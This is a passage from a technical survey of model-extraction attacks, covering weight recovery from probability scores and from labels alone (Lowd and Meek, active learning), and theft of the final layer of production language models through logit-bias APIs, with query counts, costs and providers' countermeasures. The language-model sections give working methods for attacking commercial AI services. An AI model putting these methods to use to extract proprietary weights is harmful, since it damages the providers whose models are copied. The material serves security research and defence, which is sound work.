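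Earlier work had reconstructed recognisable faces through queries alone, using about 20,600 queries for one face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues extracted the model, then ran the reconstruction on their own copy, whose probabilities differed from the target's by about 0.001. The resulting faces were visually indistinguishable from those reconstructed using the original model.

The paper gives 41,216 as both the number of equations in the system and the number of queries sent. Only the second reading fits the 20-fold saving the authors claim, since 800,000 divided by 41,216 is 19.4. At 40 equations per query, 41,216 equations would have needed only about 1,030 queries, a saving of nearly 800-fold. But the paper also describes the system as under-determined, which is wrong if 41,216 queries were sent, because they would have given about 1.6 million independent equations for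 some 400,000 recoverable numbers.

If the scores are precise, log-ratios would need 10,305 queries, which is a quarter of the number used and half of what the earlier attack needed for a single face. By the paper's count, extraction saves queries only for someone who wants at least two or three of the faces, but with log-ratios it would save queries even for one. The computation would also be shorter, because fitting the copy took 10 hours and an ordinary computer can solve a linear system with 10,305 unknowns per class in a few minutes at most.

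### The last layer of a language model

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The last step is a softmax model with one class per token, so c is the size of the vocabulary, about 100,000 for GPT-4. The softmax model's input is the hidden state, a list of d numbers that the rest of the network computes from the text. The hidden width d is usually much smaller than c. In Meta's LLaMA models, it ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

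The class scores, or logits, are Wh, where W is the matrix with one row of weights per token and h is the hidden state. In all the models so far, the user chose the inputs and solved for the weights. A user of a language model chooses the text but neither chooses nor sees h, so both W and h are unknown.

In March 2024 two teams independently showed that a user can still recover most of W. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, focused on the attack and defences against it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, focused more on what customers could do with the result. According to a blog post with the same title as the first paper, the first team discovered the method in 2020.

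Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of 1. Let W be the column (1, 2, −3), and let three prompts produce the hidden states 1, 3 and −2. The class scores are then (1, 2, −3), (3, 6, −9) and (−2, −4, 6). The user sees three numbers per prompt, but the three score vectors are multiples of one another, so they lie on a line and the hidden width must be 1.

If the hidden width is d, the outputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the c-dimensional space of class scores. If the user submits n prompts and makes the output vectors the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where W is the last layer's weight matrix and the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed d, and it equals d if W and H both have rank d. The user can therefore find the hidden width by adding prompts until the rank stops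 growing.

The service returns probabilities, which determine the class scores only up to a constant added to all of them. Subtracting the average of the log-probabilities from each one removes this constant, and Finlayson and colleagues prove that the resulting vectors still lie in a d-dimensional subspace.

Rounding errors push the outputs slightly off the subspace, so the exact rank of Q keeps growing as the user collects more outputs. Both teams therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop appears once the user has slightly more than 2,048 outputs.

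Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models. The estimated width was off by at most 1 for five of them, but for GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768. Only 757 directions have a measurable effect at that model's default precision, so the attack found its effective width.

### What the user learns about the matrix

The outputs of the toy model fit W = (1, 2, −3) with hidden states 1, 3 and −2 as well as they fit W = (2, 4, −6) with hidden states 0.5, 1.5 and −1. For larger widths, the unknown factor becomes an invertible d × d matrix G, because WH = (WG)(G⁻¹H). The user recovers WG but can't determine G.

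Any d independent output vectors, placed side by side, already form a matrix WG, where G is the matrix of their hidden states. Carlini and colleagues used more than d outputs and a singular value decomposition, which averages out some of the error. They measured the remaining error using the G that brought the recovered matrix closest to the true one. For the six open models, the error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 per entry, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

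Not knowing G leaves a fairly small gap, because G contains d² numbers while W contains cd. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden width of 4,096, G has about 4 per cent as many numbers as W.

The user can also recover the hidden state behind each later output, again up to a linear transformation. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the log-ratios of any d tokens to a reference token are enough for this. These are the same log-ratios that recover a softmax model, and the paper uses them to compress an output of c probabilities to d numbers without losing information.

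### Getting all the probabilities out of a commercial service

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also had an option called logit bias, which let users add a number between −100 and 100 to the class scores of up to 300 chosen tokens before the softmax step. Customers use it to ban some words or encourage others.

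The attack adds a large bias B to the scores of four tokens, so that the top five consists of those four and R, the most likely token without the bias. The log-probabilities of token i and R then differ by sᵢ + B − s_R, and subtracting B gives the difference between their class scores, sᵢ − s_R. For example, if a bias of 20 gives token i a log-probability of −2.0 and R one of −0.4, the difference is −1.6, so token i's unbiased score is 21.6 below R's.

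At four tokens per query, an attacker needs 25,000 queries per prompt to cover a vocabulary of 100,000, and must repeat this for slightly more than d prompts. Finding only the hidden width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs only slightly more than d tokens per prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token, which let them read the probabilities at several positions in a single query.

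OpenAI gave them permission to attack five of its models, and confirmed the widths they found.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

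They recovered the matrix only for ada and babbage, with errors below 0.0007 per entry, and deleted the data afterwards. For the other three models they recovered only the width, to keep the weights secure. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. OpenAI's service gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because it ran several copies of the model on different hardware. So they left the two most likely tokens without a bias and used the gap between them to tell which version had produced each answer.

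They concluded from the drop at about 4,600 that the true width was probably 4,096. They argued that widths are usually powers of two, and that corrupted outputs can only push the estimate up. The second argument is sound, but the first is weak, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. A safer conclusion is that the width was at most 4,650. They also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, as open models with a width of 4,096 do, but this assumes that their guess about the width is right.

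### How the providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities that users see. According to the attack code's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the method worked on OpenAI's service until 3 March 2024.

The change means an attack needs more queries, but it does not prevent one. A user who sees only the chosen token can set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always picks the token with the highest class score. The user can then find the gap between that score and another token's by raising the other token's bias until the model picks it. With a plain binary search, this takes about 10 queries per class score. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 by biasing many tokens at once, since each answer then shows that the chosen token's biased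 score is higher than all the others. The original attack took 0.25 queries per score and was more precise, with 23 correct bits on average compared with 18.

They also considered a much stricter service, which returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the user applies the bias to a token with a probability of 0.2. The top token's probability rises to 0.572, and the user can work out the 0.2 from that rise. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the top log-probability moves by only 0.0000006, which explains why this version recovers only about 6 correct bits.

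Finlayson and colleagues did not think providers needed to change anything. In their view, knowing the hidden width does not help a competitor build a better model, but it does help customers check what they are paying for. Providers evidently disagreed. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), by 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. If that is right, most commercial models are protected from the cheap version of the attack because their providers no longer return the log-probabilities it needs.

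### Narrowing down the unknown transformation

A user can learn more about G because nearly all language models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer. The usual method divides the vector by its root-mean-square value, which gives every hidden state the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. The model then stretches the sphere by learned factors and multiplies by W, which turns it into an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse.

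A user who knows the ellipsoid can undo the stretching and rule out every G that would distort the sphere. Only rotations and reflections remain, which reduces the number of unknowns from d² to about d²/2. Carlini and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the user can't narrow down G any further from queries, because rotating the hidden state and adjusting every layer to match gives different weights with identical outputs.

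Finding the ellipsoid takes far more outputs than finding the subspace, because the ellipsoid's equation has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients and each output fixes only one. For babbage-002, the ellipsoid requires about 1.2 million outputs, compared with about 1,500 for the subspace. At OpenAI's prices of September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that finding the ellipsoid would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters.

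The user must then solve for all the coefficients together, which takes time that grows with the sixth power of d. The method worked well on a model with a hidden width of 64. The team timed the fitting step for widths up to 256 and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking that figure literally. Nobody has proved that a faster algorithm is impossible.

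They propose to use this difficulty. Anyone who has recovered the subspace can invent probabilities that lie in it, but as far as anyone knows, a forger would have to find the ellipsoid before inventing probabilities that lie on it. A provider could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then check whether a disputed output came from the provider's model. In tests on open models, a model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipsoid than any other model's outputs did.

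There may be another way to find G. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, so each entry of W can take only a few values. Of all the matrices WG that fit the outputs, probably only one has entries limited to such values. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case, but particular cases could be easier.

### Why the rest of the model stays hidden

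The recovered weights are the whole model for a softmax classifier, but only a small part of a language model. The last layer of LLaMA 65B has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or 262 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the total. Someone who has these weights still can't compute the model's answer to a new prompt, because that requires the hidden state, which only the provider's servers can compute.

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, even though the attacker learns the hidden state for every prompt, up to the unknown G. The attack worked on the last layer because the outputs are a linear function of the hidden state and there are many more tokens than hidden dimensions, so the outputs lie in a small subspace. The earlier layers contain non-linear steps, so their outputs do not stay in such a subspace.

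Other attacks recover networks with several layers, but only small ones with a simple kind of non-linear step. They change a numerical input very slightly and measure how the output responds. A user of a language model can't make such small changes, because they can only replace one token with another. Language models also contain components that these attacks can't handle, are orders of magnitude larger than any network the attacks have recovered, and return answers of limited precision.

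The last layer is still somewhat useful by itself. Finlayson and colleagues show that the subspace identifies a model, down to the checkpoint (a saved stage of training). If the probabilities change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the network. A new subspace suggests that the provider retrained the whole model. A user can also find tokens that the model can never rank first, because their weights lie inside the region spanned by the other tokens' weights. The user can do this without knowing G. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) simulates the theft on open models and uses only the stolen layer to test whether a given text was in the training data.

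The last layer can be the only secret part of a network. Companies often take a published language model and train only a new final layer for their own task, such as sorting customer complaints. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied this case in 2021. An attacker can run the public part on any text and so knows the hidden state exactly. This leaves no unknown G, and the final layer is an ordinary softmax model with known inputs. If the service returns precise probabilities for every class, d + 1 texts with independent hidden states are enough to recover the layer.

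## Finding the weights from labels alone

A service that returns only labels reveals much less per query. With two classes, each answer is one bit, while a score with 16 significant digits contains about 53 bits. Without a score, the user can't compute the logit, so a query gives an equation in w and β only if it lies on the decision boundary, where w·x + β = 0 by definition.

A user who finds d points on the boundary can solve for the model. Each point gives the equation w·x + β = 0, and d independent equations determine w and β up to a common factor. The label of any point off the boundary then gives the sign of that factor. This takes one equation fewer than with scores because labels don't reveal the scale. But finding each boundary point takes a search of ten or more queries, so recovering the model from labels takes tens of queries per weight instead of one.

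### The algorithm of Lowd and Meek

In Lowd and Meek's method, each search gives a single weight directly, so there is no system of equations to solve. The user needs one positive and one negative input to start, such as a blocked message and a delivered one for a spam filter.

The user begins with the positive input and changes its features, one at a time, to their values in the negative input. The last change produces the negative input, so the label must flip at some point. The feature f whose change flips the label has a non-zero weight. The inputs just before and after the flip differ only in f, so they also reveal the sign of its weight, which is positive if the positive input has the larger value of f. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. Finding one takes at most d queries.

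The running model answers "positive" when 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ − 3 is above 0, so it labels (4, 0, 0) "positive" and (0, 0, 0) "negative". These inputs differ only in x₁, so they are a sign witness, and w₁ is positive. A user who started from (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0) would change one feature at a time, getting "positive" at (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), then "negative" at (0, 1, 0), so f would be the third feature.

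Since labels don't reveal the parameters' scale, the user can set the weight of f to 1 or −1, depending on its sign. In the running example, this sets w₁ to 1 and halves all the parameters.

Next, the user repeatedly halves the interval between the two inputs of the sign witness to find the boundary. The model returns "positive" at x₁ = 2 and "negative" at 1 and 1.5, and further queries converge to 1.5 from above. The other two features are zero at the boundary, so the threshold on the new scale is 1.5.

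The user then steps back from the boundary by 1, to (0.5, 0, 0). Because w₁ is 1, the weighted sum is now 1 below the threshold. Without this step, a search would start on the boundary and cross it at once, so the distance would not depend on the size of the weight.

From (0.5, 0, 0), the user runs a line search along each of the other features. Changing feature i by t changes the sum by wᵢt, so the label flips when wᵢt = 1, and the weight is 1/t. The label flips at −2 on feature 2 and at 0.5 on feature 3, so their weights are −0.5 and 2. The recovered model has weights (1, −0.5, 2) and threshold 1.5, which are half the true values.

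If a feature's weight is zero, changing the feature never flips the label, so the search would never end. Lowd and Meek therefore assume a known number δ such that no non-zero weight is less than δ times as large as another. Before each line search, the user tests the feature at a distance of 1/δ in both directions and sets the weight to zero if the two labels agree.

In the running model, the smallest weight is a quarter of the largest, so δ = 0.1 is safe. The input (0.5, 10, 0) is labeled negative and (0.5, −10, 0) is labeled positive, so w₂ is negative. If the user had assumed δ = 1, the test inputs would have been (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, −1, 0). Both are labeled negative, so the user would have wrongly concluded that x₂ has no effect.

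### Counting the queries

Suppose the user wants to locate the first boundary point to within 0.001 and each later flip to within 0.1 per cent of its distance. For each later flip, the user starts at a distance of 1 and doubles or halves it until the flip lies between two tested distances, then repeatedly halves the interval between them until it reaches that precision.

| Feature | Tests for a zero weight | Doubling or halving the distance | Narrowing the interval | Total |
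|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | none | none | 12 | 12 |
| x₂ | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| x₃ | 2 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

The total is 41 queries, compared with four when the service returns scores. If the user takes the middle of each final interval, the recovered weights are −0.4998 and 1.999 instead of −0.5 and 2.

Each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes 3 or 4 more queries per weight, because dividing the error by ten takes slightly more than three halvings. Small weights also need few extra queries, since a weight a thousand times smaller than the reference weight takes about ten more doublings. Features with zero weight take only the two test queries, so a model whose weights are mostly zero takes fewer queries to recover.

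The user has to run each search one query at a time. But once the first search finds the point (0.5, 0, 0), the searches along different features are independent and can run in parallel. With 112 features, the user could send 111 queries at a time and finish in about 15 rounds.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lowd and Meek's Theorem 5.1 covers classifiers in which no ratio between two non-zero weights is smaller than δ in magnitude. Given one positive and one negative input, the algorithm uses a polynomial number of queries to find each weight's ratio to the reference weight within a factor of 1 + ε.

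The accuracy depends on two errors. The search along feature f stops up to ε/4 short of the boundary, so after the step back the sum is between 1 and 1 + ε/4 below the threshold, instead of exactly 1. Each later line search can be off by another factor of 1 + ε/4. Together the errors multiply to at most

(1 + ε/4)² = 1 + ε/2 + ε²/16,

which is below 1 + ε for every ε below 8. There is a small flaw in the zero test. Because the gap can be slightly more than 1, a weight of exactly δ times the reference weight may not flip the label at a distance of 1/δ. Testing slightly further out avoids the problem.

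The bound on the total number of queries is the sum of the bounds for each step. The walk takes at most d queries. The first binary search takes about log₂(1/ε) queries, plus a term that grows with the number of digits in the starting inputs. Each of the other features takes about log₂(1/ε) queries, plus the logarithm of the ratio between its weight and the reference weight.

This last term could be arbitrarily large if the weights could be any real numbers. Lowd and Meek therefore assume that the owner stores the classifier in a limited number of digits, which they call size(c). Every nonzero parameter then lies between 2^−size(c) and 2^size(c) in magnitude, so the logarithm is at most proportional to size(c). The total is linear in d, which is much better than a polynomial bound guarantees in general.

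The same assumption makes exact recovery possible. Numbers with a limited number of digits can't be arbitrarily close together, so a precise enough estimate leaves only one candidate. According to Lowd and Meek, this happens when ε and δ are both 2^(−2·size(c)).

Suppose the user knows the running example's parameters are whole numbers between −9 and 9. The estimate of −0.4998 for w₂/w₁ must then be −1/2, because the nearest other ratios of such numbers are −4/9 and −5/9. Likewise, the estimate of 1.999 must be 2, and the threshold divided by w₁ must be 3/2. The weights and threshold are therefore in the ratio 2 : −1 : 4 : 3, which is all the user can learn from labels.

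Most services store weights in double precision, so recovering each weight exactly takes more than 50 halvings. That close to the boundary, the service's rounding errors start to determine the label, so a careful user would probably stop somewhat earlier.

### When the inputs have limits

The theorem also assumes that the user can set every feature to any real number, but many services accept only a limited range. If the model in the running example required x₂ to be between −1 and 1, the user could not observe the label flip at x₂ = −2.

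The user can get around this by stepping back a shorter distance. From (1.4, 0, 0), the sum is only 0.1 below the threshold, so the label flips when feature 2 reaches −0.2, and the weight is −0.1/0.2 = −0.5 as before. But an error of 0.001 in the first boundary point is now 1 per cent of the gap instead of 0.1 per cent, so the first search needs a few more halvings.

Yes/no features are a harder case. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attack fails when the service applies one-hot encoding itself, because a user who can only choose a category can't set its feature to a value like 0.3, as a line search requires.

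The user can also find a feature's weight by searching along a different feature. Suppose x₂ and x₃ in the running model are yes/no features and only x₁ is numeric. With x₂ and x₃ both off, the label flips at x₁ = 1.5. Turning on x₂ alone moves the flip to 2, a shift of +0.5, so w₂ is −0.5 times w₁. Turning on x₃ alone moves it to −0.5, a shift of −2, so w₃ is twice w₁. The method therefore needs only one numeric feature with a non-zero weight, provided that feature can move far enough to offset the others. If the service also sorts numeric fields into bins, as Amazon's did by default, every feature is yes/no and this method fails too.

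### What the searches cost in practice

Tramèr and colleagues tried the algorithm on the six two-class logistic regressions they had already extracted from scores. They allowed each attack between 0.5 and 100 queries per parameter. The line searches began to work well at about 2,050 queries on average, and at 5,650 for the largest model. This is about 50 times as many queries as the attack on scores needed.

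At Google's minimum price in 2016, the 5,650 queries needed to recover the model from labels cost $2.83, compared with 6 cents for recovering it from scores. At a tenth of a second per query, the label-only attack would take less than ten minutes. Withholding scores therefore makes a linear model more expensive to copy, but hardly enough to deter anyone.

Fifty queries per parameter is also more than most attackers would need. It allows about 45 halvings per weight, while the 14 or 15 queries per weight in the table above already give an accuracy of about 0.1 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues probably used so many because they ran each search to a higher precision.

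### Retraining a copy on the answers

Instead of working out the weights one by one, an attacker can collect labelled inputs and train a new model on them. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the inputs:

- Uniform retraining draws all of them at random from the feature space.
- Line-search retraining uses line searches to find inputs close to the target's boundary, then trains on those.
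- Adaptive retraining works in rounds. The attacker trains a first copy on random inputs, picks new inputs close to the copy's own boundary, asks the target to label them, and trains again.

Adaptive retraining queries the target at points where the copy is least certain, which lie near the copy's own boundary. Far from that boundary, the attacker can usually predict the target's answer, so a query there reveals little. As the copy improves, its boundary moves closer to the target's, and so do the queries.

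An attacker who chooses each query using the earlier answers can need far fewer queries than one who picks inputs at random. Suppose a model has one feature and a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. A thousand random queries usually narrow the threshold to an interval a few thousandths wide, but ten well-chosen ones do as well by halving the interval each time. For a model with d features, according to the results that Chandrasekaran and colleagues review, the number of random queries needed to reach an error of ε is roughly proportional to d/ε. An attacker who selects the inputs needs only about d·log(1/ε) queries, under some assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

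In the experiments, both methods that searched for the boundary did better than uniform retraining, and adaptive retraining was the best of the three. With 827 queries on average, or 20 per parameter, it produced copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99 per cent of inputs. At small budgets, it also beat Lowd and Meek's algorithm, probably because that algorithm handles one feature at a time and has no weights for the remaining features if the queries run out, while retraining estimates all the weights from the start. Lowd and Meek's algorithm was clearly better once the budget covered a line search for every feature.

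Adaptive retraining also produced copies whose accuracy hardly changed when the service did the one-hot encoding and the attackers could submit only ordinary records. Retraining is therefore the more practical method for an attacker who wants a usable copy of a model with many categorical fields. Line searches are better for an attacker who wants precise weights and can choose numeric inputs freely.

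### Newer algorithms for two classes

Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out that extracting a model from labels is the same task as query synthesis, a kind of active learning in which the learner makes up its own inputs and asks for their labels. Any query synthesis algorithm is therefore also an extraction attack. They tested two algorithms that other researchers had developed.

The first algorithm tracks the version space, the set of all weight vectors that fit the answers so far. Each label rules out the vectors on one side of a hyperplane in the space of possible weights. The algorithm approximates the remaining set and constructs an input whose label will shrink it quickly. On a model of handwritten digits with 64 features, it needed 900 queries to reduce the geometric error, the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors after both are scaled to length 1, to 0.0001.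 That is about 14 queries per weight and costs 9 cents at Amazon's price.

The second algorithm, dimension coupling, splits a problem with d features into d − 1 smaller ones and combines the results. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report how many times more queries Lowd and Meek's algorithm used, and the last column below is calculated from those ratios.

| Data set | Queries, Lowd and Meek | Geometric error, Lowd and Meek | Queries for an error of 0.01, dimension coupling |
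|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | 113 |
| Breast cancer | 940 | 0.162 | 295 |
| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | 717 |

The older algorithm looks worse in this comparison than it should. If every weight is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, the geometric error is at most about 2ε. An error of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees between the two weight vectors, so the searches must have been far less accurate than the theorem requires, even though they used nearly 30 queries per weight.

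This may be because the line searches stopped at a fixed interval width instead of a fixed percentage of the distance. If the walk happens to pick a reference feature with a very small weight, and another feature's weight is 2,000 times as large, the label flips at a distance of only 0.0005 along that other feature. A search that stops when the interval is 0.001 wide can't measure that distance.

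In theory, the newer algorithms have an advantage when some weights are small. Lowd and Meek's algorithm takes about d·log(1/(aε)) queries, where a is the size of the smallest weight after scaling the vector to length 1. The version-space algorithm takes about d·log(1/ε) queries however small the weights are. But a appears only inside a logarithm, so the difference is a few queries per weight.

The main experiments make the newer algorithms look easier to use than they are, because the algorithms stopped when the copy was close enough to the true weights, which a real attacker doesn't know. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues got similar results when they stopped once the copy no longer changed much.

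They also tested only models without a bias, whose boundary passes through the origin. An attacker can adapt the algorithms to a model with a bias by treating β as the weight of an extra feature t. Since w·x + βt = t(w·(x/t) + β), the attacker can submit x/t to the service and reverse the label if t is negative.

### Curved boundaries

Some non-linear classifiers are linear in a longer list of features. For example, a support vector machine with a quadratic kernel and one input x has a boundary of the form w₁x + w₂x² + β = 0. Tramèr and colleagues note that Lowd and Meek's algorithm can recover such a model by treating x and x² as separate features.

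Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that the attacker can't always submit the necessary inputs. If the features are x and x², for example, a line search along the first would have to vary x while holding x² fixed, which is impossible. The attacker can instead look for boundary points among the inputs that do exist. If the label flips at x = 1 and x = 3, the equations w₁ + w₂ + β = 0 and 3w₁ + 9w₂ + β = 0 give w₁ = −4w₂ and β = 3w₂. These determine the model up to a scale factor, and the label at x = 2 determines the sign of that factor.

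### Several classes

When a linear model has several classes, its label is the class with the highest score. Softmax and one-vs-rest models with the same scores give the same label, because both ways of turning scores into probabilities keep the classes in the same order.

Lowd and Meek's algorithm doesn't work on these models as it stands, because the boundary around a class consists of several flat pieces, one for each neighbouring class, and line searches along different features can hit different pieces. Suppose a model has two features and three classes, A, B and C, with scores 0, x₁ − 1 and 2x₂ − 2. From (0, 0), which is in class A, the label changes to B at x₁ = 1 and to C at x₂ = 1. If the user treats B and C as "not A", the algorithm returns the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 as the boundary. That line puts (0.9, 0.9) outside A, but the scores there are 0, −0.1 and −0.2, so the model labels it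 A.

The user can avoid this mistake by noting which class each flip leads to and by searching close to a known boundary point to stay on the same piece. Near (1, 0), changing x₂ doesn't affect where A turns into B, so the boundary between them is x₁ = 1. Near (0, 1), changing x₁ doesn't affect where A turns into C, so the boundary between them is x₂ = 1. B's score therefore exceeds A's by λ(x₁ − 1), and C's exceeds A's by μ(x₂ − 1), for some positive λ and μ. One point on the boundary between B and C, such as (3, 2), gives 2λ = μ. Setting λ to 1 recovers the original scores.

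This takes roughly one run of the two-class algorithm for every class after the first. At 15 queries per weight, the digits model with 64 features and 10 classes would take about 9,000 queries. This estimate assumes that the user has an example of every class and can find a large enough piece of boundary for each one.

Tramèr and colleagues used retraining instead. With 100·c·(d + 1) queries, or 100 per parameter, their copies agreed with the targets on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The attack took 26,000 queries on average. The digits model took 65,000, which would cost $6.50 at Amazon's price. Their attack using scores did equally well or better with a hundredth of the queries, and solving with log-ratios would take only 65 queries for the digits model.

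Adaptive retraining was again the best method. Line-search retraining did no better than retraining on random inputs, possibly because the searches were spread over many pieces of the decision boundary. All three methods made fewer errors on real test records than on random test inputs, which suggests that most real records lie far from any boundary. An attacker who only wants a copy to serve ordinary customers could probably use fewer queries.

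A model can also have a class that it never returns as a label. Suppose a softmax model has one feature, x, and class scores 0, 1 + 2x and −1 + x. The third class beats the first only when x is above 1 and beats the second only when x is below −2, so it never has the highest score. An attacker who sees precise probabilities can find the third class's weights in two queries. No number of label queries can reveal those weights, though an attacker who only wants to copy the labels doesn't need them.

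### Is there a better method for several classes?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues expected active learning to extend to several classes, but tested it only on two. *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries* (Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2018) gives theoretical results for a related problem, in which a space is divided into convex regions with different labels. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The classes of a linear model form such regions, because a class that has the highest score at both ends of a segment also has the highest score in between.

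For a fixed number of convex regions, a known algorithm learns to name, for any point, a label that occurs within distance ε of it. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of dimensions and in log(1/ε). Choosing the inputs therefore keeps the number of queries low when there are few classes. However, the algorithm works for any convex regions, so it doesn't exploit the fact that c linear scores determine all the boundaries of a linear classifier.

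Random inputs also work, but the attacker needs more of them. According to *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (2025), about dc/ε correctly labelled random examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each label gives c − 1 inequalities, since the winning class must score at least as high as every other, and a linear program finds weights that satisfy them all. For 99.9 per cent agreement (ε = 0.001), the formula gives about 1,000 examples per parameter, ten times as many as adaptive retraining used. This comparison is rough because the formula leaves out constants.

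Recent work on extraction from labels has mostly dealt with neural networks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, start with a network that has no hidden layers, which is a linear classifier, and then extend their attack to deeper networks. The attack handles only two classes and recovers the model up to a positive constant. Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that returning only labels does not protect linear classifiers from extraction. Chen, Dong and colleagues note that several papers before theirs had described it as a defence against exact extraction of neural networks.

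Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, extended the approach to several classes and recovered 935,370 parameters of a ten-class image classifier. The networks they attack are linear within small regions of the input space, so the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces. The attack follows this boundary until it bends, which shows that a hidden neuron has switched on or off. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) analyse and develop this attack further. In a softmax model without hidden layers, the boundary between two classes stays flat until it reaches the region of a third class.

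## Why linearity keeps the number of queries small

A linear classifier has only d + 1 unknown numbers, and each answer gives a simple condition on them. In the three-feature model, the score of 0.7311 at (0, 0, 1) gives the equation β + w₃ = 1. If the service returns only the label "positive", the user still learns that β + w₃ > 0, which rules out half of the possible directions of the vector (β, w).

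Two other properties matter as much as the small number of unknowns. An answer about one input limits what the labels can be everywhere else, and a computer can solve linear equations and inequalities without getting stuck at a wrong solution. A model that lacks either property can take far more queries to recover, even if it has few unknowns.

### Why few unknowns are not enough

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares linear classifiers with interval classifiers, which label a number between 0 and 1 positive if it lies between a and b. An interval classifier has two unknowns, one fewer than a linear classifier with two features. Yet finding the interval with an error of ε can take about 1/ε label queries, even if the user can choose any input. If the interval is 0.001 long, a "negative" at 0.3 rules out only the intervals that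 contain 0.3, so the user may have to try about 1,000 places. Once a query lands inside the interval, the user can easily find both ends by binary search.

A linear classifier's positive region can't be hidden like this, because unless all the weights are zero, half of all directions lead to positive inputs if the user goes far enough. Suppose 1,000 inputs are evenly spaced on a circle, and the decision boundary is a line that separates the only positive one from the rest. A user who can ask only about those 1,000 inputs may need 999 queries, because each negative answer eliminates only one candidate. A user who can submit any input can ask about a point far to the right of the circle. That point is positive if the positive input is on the right half of the circle and negative if it is on the left half, so one answer eliminates about 500 candidates. The user can find the positive input with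 about ten such queries.

Wang and Dughmi use a similar construction to show how much it helps to choose inputs freely. For linear classifiers with two features, a user who must pick from a given set of inputs needs on the order of 1/ε queries in the worst case, while one who can make up inputs needs on the order of ln(1/ε).

### The fewest labels that could be enough

Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out that extracting a model from labels is the same task as learning it from queries the learner makes up, so any limit proved for such learning also applies to attackers.

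Counting gives one such limit. Each label carries at most one bit, so m labels have at most 2^m possible combinations. The attacker's guess depends only on the labels, so there are at most 2^m possible guesses. For the attack to work on every target, these guesses must include a good one for each target.

Labels don't reveal the length of w, so for a model without a bias the attacker only needs to recover its direction. With two features, the possible directions form a circle of circumference 2π. About π/ε directions fit on this circle if neighboring ones are slightly more than 2ε apart. No guess can be within ε of two of them, so the attacker needs a different guess for each, or about 31,400 guesses for ε = 0.0001. Fourteen labels allow only 16,384 different guesses and fifteen allow 32,768, so the attacker needs at least 15 queries.

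With d features, the directions form a sphere. Suppose we choose directions one at a time, each more than 2ε from all the earlier ones, until there is no room for another. Every point on the sphere is then within 2ε of a chosen direction, so caps of radius 2ε around the chosen directions cover the whole sphere. A small cap of radius r covers at most r^(d−1)/2 of the surface, so there are at least 2/(2ε)^(d−1) chosen directions. The attacker needs a separate guess for each, which gives

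2^m ≥ 2/(2ε)^(d−1), or m ≥ 1 + (d − 1)·log₂(1/(2ε)).

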